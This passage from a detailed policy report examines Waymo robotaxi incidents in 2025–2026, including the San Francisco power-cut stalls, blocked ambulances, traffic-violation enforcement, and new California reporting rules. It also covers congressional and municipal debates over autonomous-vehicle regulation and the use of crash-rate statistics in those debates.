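The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a stuck Waymo blocked a Muni bus or train, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers its count far too low because staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo logged 1,593 stops, which supports that view, since 42 incidents would account for only a tiny share of them even if some involved several cars. Some of the congestion would have happened without robotaxis, and the city acknowledges that it cannot separate this from the congestion they caused.

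Waymo told the commission that it could not speculate about first responders' experience and that the event raised no safety issue for new rules to address. That is hard to accept given what happened with the ambulance. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

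### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more evidence that a signal is dark and cuts their requests to remote staff. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also sets off an internal alert. The first change seems more valuable, because the queue grows only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and said it had trained more hotline staff and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more remote capacity.

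These changes deal mainly with dark signals. On 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in travel lanes and trapped Muni shuttles. The signals were working that night, and the problem was crowds and traffic. Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for big events before they deploy. An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut or the fireworks, since it could bring down the phone networks that remote assistance presumably needs.

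The state did not require such a test before approving Waymo's expansion. San Diego's transit agency protested the expansion, citing the power cut, but commission staff ruled that the objection fell outside their review and that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road. They asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions and approved the application on 14 August (California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)).

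### Ambulances and emergency scenes elsewhere

On 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. The car was picking up a passenger nearby, according to Axios (2026). In July NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, rejected the industry's usual defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

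The letter contains no count, dates or company names, although Axios was certain it was aimed at Waymo. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. He promised meetings with developers and further use of the agency's enforcement powers, but did not specify a penalty.

### Violations with nobody to ticket

On the last weekend of September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for making an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because state law required them to issue moving violations to a driver or operator, according to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025).

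Parking tickets can be counted because they attach to the car. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines of $957,008, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. The rate rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, but the fleet also grew. Austin's count is much lower, at 83, according to the headline of Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). Ticket counts depend on how many parking officers a city employs, so the lower number cannot show that Waymo parks better in Austin.

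### The cat

In October 2025 a Waymo ran over and killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo did not have to report this to the DMV because, as The Frisc explained, the state's crash-reporting rule then covered testing but not commercial service. Companies reported such crashes anyway.

It is less clear whether federal rules required Waymo to report the cat's death. A cat is not an obvious road user under NHTSA's order, but the law generally treats a pet as its owner's property. If the order covers pets as property, Waymo had to include the death in a monthly report, regardless of the value of the damage, because its car was the only vehicle involved. If animals fall outside the order's definition, Waymo had no federal duty to report it. Either way, the death would not affect Waymo's injury rate, which counts only people. Nor would the death of Leo,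 a dog whose owner had to have him put down after a Waymo hit him in the Western Addition neighbourhood.

### California's new records

A 2024 state law, AB 1777, created the notice of noncompliance as a substitute for the traffic ticket. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) puts it into effect from 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent violation can leave a notice in the car or send it to the company. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

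The notice carries no fine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. It also noted that police need not send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report its own violations. Having police send a copy would fix this at little cost. The DMV has since said that repeated or severe violations may lead to "incremental enforcement actions", according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

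The notices are part of a wider revision that the state approved on 28 April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the changes. Companies must report crashes whatever permit they hold, as well as their mileage and every "immobilisation". They must answer first responders within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The 30-second rule would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but a prompt answer may not get a car moved, because San Francisco's fire department said remote staff sometimes cannot move one.

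The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or type of road. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so its freeway order against Waymo in November used a power it had gained that spring.

The new immobilisation reports would miss most of what happened in the power cut. They and the utilities commission's older stoppage reports use different definitions:

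| | Stoppage event (utilities commission) | Immobilisation (DMV) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stop that counts | Two minutes | None |
| How the stop ends | With any outside help, including remote advice | A person drives the car, on the spot or remotely, or retrieves it |
| Where | No limit to travel lanes, judging by Waymo's count | In an active travel lane |
| Waymo's total for 20 December | 1,593 | At most about 64 |

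A Waymo that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove on after a remote agent answered would count as a stoppage event but not an immobilisation. The DMV's form does collect useful details, such as how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars from the same company were stuck at once.

By early December 2026, neither the notices nor the immobilisation reports seem to have led to a public count. Waymo first claimed that its December stoppage figures were confidential, then released them voluntarily but reserved the right to keep its regular quarterly reports secret. San Francisco still cannot see where those stops happened or how long they lasted. The city has asked the commission to reject such confidentiality claims because it says it needs the information to plan for disasters.

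### Whether anyone could calculate a rate

The commission could already calculate a rate of long stops, because it receives both Waymo's stoppage reports and its mileage. The public has the mileage but not the reports. The DMV should be able to calculate a similar rate for immobilisations once it has a few months of data.

An average would still not show that the power cut stopped many cars at once, which was the worst part. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week that autumn, and roughly half of its driverless miles have been in California, which suggests about 14 million miles there in the quarter. The 64 retrievals come to between four and five per million miles, the same rate as if 64 cars had broken down one at a time on quiet streets over three months. A useful figure would therefore need the length of each stop and the number of cars stuck at the same time, both of which the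 DMV now collects for immobilisations.

A rate for blocked ambulances is harder to calculate. It should be based on the number of times a Waymo encountered an emergency vehicle or scene. Waymo's software could probably log these encounters, much as NHTSA has asked the company to count encounters with stopped school buses. Nobody records how often human drivers block ambulances, so the only practical comparison is with Waymo's own earlier record.

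The number of moving-violation notices per million miles would depend on police attention as much as on driving. An officer may be keener to stop a car with no driver, or may not bother when the notice carries no fine. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require a source that records both the same way, such as red-light cameras, and the mileage of each group on the same streets. Waymo could supply its own violations and mileage from its driving logs, but no California rule requires it to report violations that no officer saw.

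## How the record is used in arguments over robotaxi law

In 2026, Waymo's safety record became evidence in a dispute over who should write the rules for driverless cars. Waymo and its allies in Congress want one national framework, but many cities want more control over their own streets. Supporters of faster deployment mostly cite Waymo's crash rates, while opponents mostly cite incidents involving school buses, blocked ambulances and construction zones, which crash rates leave out. As a result, the two sides often quote accurate figures about different things.

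### The Senate hearing of February 2026

On 4 February 2026, twelve days after a Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles* lists four witnesses: Lars Moravy of Tesla, Waymo's chief safety officer Mauricio Peña, Jeff Farrah of the industry's trade association, and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith.

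In written testimony, Peña (2026) told senators that Waymo's cars had 10 times fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers, and five times fewer injury crashes. These are Waymo's published comparisons, rounded and expressed as multiples. Peña said the human drivers drove "in the same conditions", an overstatement that Waymo repeated in its March announcement. The written testimony does not mention the Santa Monica crash, the school bus recall or remote assistance.

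Peña also described how Waymo approves its software. The Safety Board, which decides on recalls, consists of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives, and Waymo releases no update without this review process. If that rule already applied in August 2025, the update that made cars drive past stopped school buses also went through the review. Peña cited an audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, but it examined how Waymo builds its safety argument, not how its cars perform.

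Remote assistance drew much of the attention. Peña confirmed that some staff who advise Waymo's cars work in the Philippines, and SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) reported alarm in both parties about cybersecurity and national security. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written to Waymo the day before, complaining that it gave the public little information. He put similar questions to other companies, including the self-driving truck developer Aurora, which replied on 17 February (Aurora, 2026). Waymo replied that it had four remote assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report. Only a separate US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped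 car.

The public record gives little support to concerns about where Waymo's remote agents are located. The agent in the best-documented mistake, who wrongly told a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, was in Michigan. A foreign workforce may create security risks that crash data would not reveal. But how often agents answer wrongly and how long cars wait for them matter more for road safety, and Waymo has published neither figure.

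### The bills in Congress

Peña asked Congress to put a national framework for automated vehicles into the surface transportation bill, the large law that periodically renews federal highway and transit programmes. The main proposals had reached these stages:

| Proposal | What it would do | Last known step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Set national safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles, allow cars without steering wheels | House subcommittee approved it 12–11 on 10 February |
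| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | Change a range of federal vehicle rules | Full House committee approved it 48–1 on 21 May |
| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Set national procedures for automated vehicles at emergency scenes | Introduced in late July |
| Surface transportation bill | Renew highway and transit programmes | Still in dispute on 18 November |

Some reports made the SELF DRIVE Act sound further along than it was. Smart Cities Dive (2026) and Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, attributed the 12–11 vote to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee, but the committee's memo (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026) shows that this was a subcommittee session. CongressDocket, a third-party tracker, still listed the bill at the subcommittee stage in June, after the full committee had approved the broader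 bill, one of the 16 in *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026). Congress can fold one bill into another, so the tracker's listing doesn't settle what will happen to the text.

Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who was the main sponsor of the SELF DRIVE Act, said it would fill gaps in safety rules. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted against it, though she still expected a bipartisan law. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), an industry group that represents Waymo pushed for the bill and unions opposed it.

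The larger package has moved slowly. In June, Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026) reported that the Senate had yet to write its version, with a deadline of 30 September. Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reported that petitioners were still urging Democrats in November to abandon the bill. The process is further complicated because the House transportation committee handles commercial motor vehicles, while Energy and Commerce handles the safety of cars, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

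The Waymo record is most relevant to the clause that would override state law. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways within six days, while NHTSA's investigation of collisions with gates and other objects lasted 14 months. A federal law that took away the state's permit powers would remove the fastest tool any regulator has used against Waymo. Peña's complaint about a patchwork of state rules is fair, since 50 different reporting systems would help nobody. Congress could set national vehicle standards and still let states restrict a fleet where it is causing a hazard.

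The administration has promoted automated vehicles while preparing to regulate how they drive. In July it was drafting rules for how they behave on the road in response to mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a new strategy for automated vehicles, according to Guthrie's *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built* (2026).

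Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from San Mateo, introduced the emergency response bill. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that San Francisco's leaders supported it. Maxwell's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026) listed delays to emergency crews, traffic jams and drives through construction zones as the incidents behind the bill. DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026) pointed to the power cut and the jams on 4 July. This is a sound use of the record, because the bill addresses the failures its supporters cite.

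### San Diego asks for control

On 14 September 2026, San Diego's city council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The resolution does not itself regulate driverless cars, because in California that power belongs to the state. The headline of Giraudet (2026), *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, suggests otherwise.

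Waymo had taken its first public riders in San Diego only 13 days before the council's vote, so the council could not have relied on a local crash record. Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, linked the vote to robotaxis that had impeded first responders elsewhere. Labour leaders and transport workers joined councilmembers Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert to make the case that day, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026).

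The campaign had first focused on jobs. After Waymo announced its plans for San Diego in November 2025, Elo-Rivera proposed a resolution to the region's transit board, which regulates taxis, and the board passed it 12–1 in January, 10News reported. A statement published by the City of San Diego (2026) reads, "We're not anti-technology—we're pro-worker, pro-safety, and pro-democracy." Mikhail Hussein, who leads the city's taxi workers' union, said in OB Rag's *Roadblocks Mount to Waymo Coming to San Diego* (2025) that many professional drivers would lose their main source of income.

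Advocates for people who cannot drive disagreed about what to ask for. Paul Downey, an advocate for older people, told Times of San Diego (2026) that he supported regulation but that "blanket opposition" sent the wrong signal in an ageing city. The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) urged the city to regulate Waymo so that its arrival did not worsen inequities for disabled and older people. Peña had presented disabled and older people to the Senate as beneficiaries.

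Local officials renewed their demand for local control in November, citing California's freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). The freeway ban is weak evidence for local control because the state imposed it using its own powers (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The San Francisco power cut is better evidence because the city's dispatchers and fire crews bore much of the burden.

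In April, a resolution before the Los Angeles City Council (2026) supported a narrower measure, SB 1246, a state bill that would set penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle for obstructing emergency operations and require monthly public reports on stoppages. Those reports would provide information missing from Waymo's crash data. The same month, the Los Angeles City Council (2026) adopted a committee report on the federal investigations into Waymo. An open investigation is a good reason for a city to ask questions, but it is not proof of a defect.

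### New York and Boston

New York still requires a human operator behind the wheel, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026), and city leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed ordinances that would ban automated vehicles. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited commercial services in the state outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support.

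New York's dispute has also produced the clearest misuse of the crash data. Hunter College researchers and Open Plans compared Waymo with the city's taxi and ride-hail drivers, and have since retracted the comparison.

A better argument for both cities is that Waymo's record comes from elsewhere, and none of the five areas in its published comparison has regular heavy snow. Peña told senators that Waymo judges its software ready for a particular set of operating conditions and a particular scale. By that standard, a good record in Phoenix does not establish readiness for a Boston winter. That is a reason to require evidence from winter driving before paid service begins, but a poor reason for a permanent ban, which would prevent anyone from gathering that evidence. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 and should soon have some winter data from there.

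### The case for faster deployment

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, made the public-health argument for robotaxis in a New York Times essay in December 2025. He compared Waymo's results with a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. On this view, a legislator who chooses to delay robotaxis causes injuries, even though no one can tell which ones the delay caused.

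Waymo (2026) put a number on the benefit in March, estimating that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The figure is easy to check:

crashes prevented per week = miles per week × (human rate − Waymo rate)

At 4 million miles a week, the difference between the human rate of 0.214 serious crashes per million miles and Waymo's rate of 0.011 is 0.81 crashes a week, or one every 8.6 days. Waymo was driving slightly more than 4 million miles a week, so eight days is about right. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, but the interval would stay between eight and ten days even if the true count were nearer one or nine, because nearly all of the difference comes from the human rate.

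The weaker assumption is that every Waymo mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. Nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven without a passenger. If riders would otherwise have driven themselves, Waymo replaces only about 2 million human-driven miles a week, and the estimate falls to one crash prevented every 18 days. If they would have taken an Uber, which also drives empty between fares, the estimate is somewhere between that and the original figure. Some riders would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, which lowers the benefit further.

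Waymo's figure comes to about 42 serious crashes avoided a year, very few compared with the roughly 40,000 people who die on US roads annually. The argument for moving quickly therefore depends on growth. If Waymo expands from 4,000 cars to the planned 20,000 and each new car does as well, a year's delay would lead to around 170 more serious crashes, or perhaps half that if many of the miles don't replace human driving.

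Slotkin's comparison with a clinical trial is persuasive about the size of the effect but less so about the quality of the evidence. Trials assign patients at random and usually have an independent board monitoring the data. Waymo chose its own benchmark, though the insurance institute's separate study reached nearly the same figure for injury crashes. Doctors keep monitoring a drug after approval, and regulators withdraw bad batches. Supporters of rapid deployment can accept similar oversight of robotaxis without giving up their argument.

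Other supporters have attacked opponents' motives. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blamed the industry that profits from crash injuries. Lawyers who represent crash victims have a financial interest, but so does Waymo, and neither interest changes the crash rates.

### The case for caution

Some opponents of the SELF DRIVE Act consider the data insufficient. Consumer Reports and the IIHS had separately raised concerns with NHTSA about the public crash reports. Waymo has answered part of this complaint by publishing its mileage and by asking Congress, in Peña's testimony, for a national repository of crashes and miles. The repository would give outsiders mileage data, which NHTSA declined to add to its own order. But Peña gives only crashes and mileage as examples of its contents, so it might leave out the long stops that San Francisco wants included.

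Unions argue mainly that robotaxis will eliminate jobs, a concern that crash data cannot address. Peña cited an estimate of 190 jobs for every 1,000 vehicles, linking to a study published by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Only 65 of those jobs are in maintenance, upgrades and repairs, and the rest are in making and distributing the cars. By that estimate, Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 would support around 260 continuing jobs, while a taxi fleet of the same size would need at least 4,000 drivers. Depot and remote staff would add to Waymo's total, and not every robotaxi ride replaces a driver's work. Even so, the unions are probably right that there would be fewer jobs overall. Whether safer roads justify that loss is a political question, and lawmakers could reasonably respond by helping displaced drivers.

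The strongest argument for caution is that Waymo's low average crash rate does not excuse a recurring fault that the company could correct. The choice is usually between letting a faulty Waymo keep driving and keeping it off certain streets until engineers have fixed it, and seldom between a faulty Waymo and a human driver. Austin's school officials made roughly this argument when they asked Waymo to stop driving during bus hours. The children crossing in front of those buses had not chosen to accept a robotaxi's risks in return for its benefits.

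Waymo's refusal can also be defended on safety grounds, because a halt would have put some riders into human-driven cars. If 30 percent of Waymo's roughly 150,000 weekly miles in Austin fell within the hours the district named, a halt would have replaced 45,000 miles a week with human driving. At Waymo's overall rates, that would cause one additional serious crash in about 110 school weeks. Over the same period, at the district's count of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would illegally pass about 165 school buses. The halt would therefore have prevented more serious injuries than it caused only if more than one in 165 of those passes seriously hurt a child.

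Nobody knows that probability. Austin had recorded 24 violations by mid-January 2026 with no reported collision, but a record that short is compatible with a collision in as many as one in eight passes. The uncertainty favours the narrower remedy of keeping the cars off streets where buses stop.

### Crash counts without miles

News coverage of the Senate hearing often gave totals. SFist (2026), for example, reported more than 20 Waymos passing school buses in Austin and six in Atlanta. Twenty cases are enough to show that the software has a fault, because a competent driver stops every time, but they cannot show whether Waymo's cars pass buses more often than human drivers do.

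Crash counts are most misleading when compared over time. At its present crash rate and mileage, Waymo has about 34 injury crashes a quarter. With five times as many cars driving equally well, it would have about 170, and a news outlet could truthfully report a fivefold rise. Waymo's own count of crashes avoided will also grow with the fleet, even if its software never improves. With five times as many cars, one serious crash prevented every eight days would become one every day or two.

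### Applying Waymo's rate to other companies

When the SELF DRIVE Act passed its subcommittee, the chairman, Gus Bilirakis, called autonomous vehicles "a tool to save lives by reducing human error". The bill would cover every manufacturer, but the evidence that driverless cars reduce injuries comes almost entirely from Waymo.

Applying Waymo's record to other robotaxi companies can be very misleading. Cruise's early crash rate in San Francisco was much higher than Waymo's, so anyone who had used Waymo's figures to vouch for Cruise in 2023 would have been wrong.

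Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, both report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, but those reports contain no mileage, and neither company appears to publish anything like Waymo's mileage files. Tesla does publish the distance between crashes for customers' cars that use its driver-assistance software. A human has to supervise those cars, so the figure measures the software and the driver together. Tesla also withheld the narratives from its 2025 reports on robotaxi crashes in Austin, so outsiders have little basis for judging fault. Zoox's software recalls describe particular faults but give no crash rate.

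A smaller company could make a useful case for its safety with far fewer than Waymo's 271 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no injury crashes in about 800,000 driverless miles could rule out the average human rate in Waymo's benchmark, 3.77 per million. Ruling out a rate worse than Waymo's would take about 4.5 million miles with no injury crashes. For serious injuries, ruling out even the human rate would take around 14 million miles. For ordinary injuries, the main obstacle is disclosure. Peña's proposals, a documented safety case from each manufacturer and a public repository of crashes and miles, would make each company's reputation depend on its own record. They would also favour the company that already has the best reputation.

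### What the public thinks

Public trust has lagged behind the crash data. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association, a motorists' organisation, found that 13 percent of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving car, up from 9 percent a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid to. The survey asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and Waymo has driven most of its miles since then, so the results are a poor guide to what people in Phoenix or San Francisco think of Waymo now.

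The focus on safety may also be misplaced. Axios cited UC San Diego research in which job losses stood out among people's worries. If that holds more widely, further evidence that Waymo crashes less often will do little to win over the people campaigning against it in San Diego.
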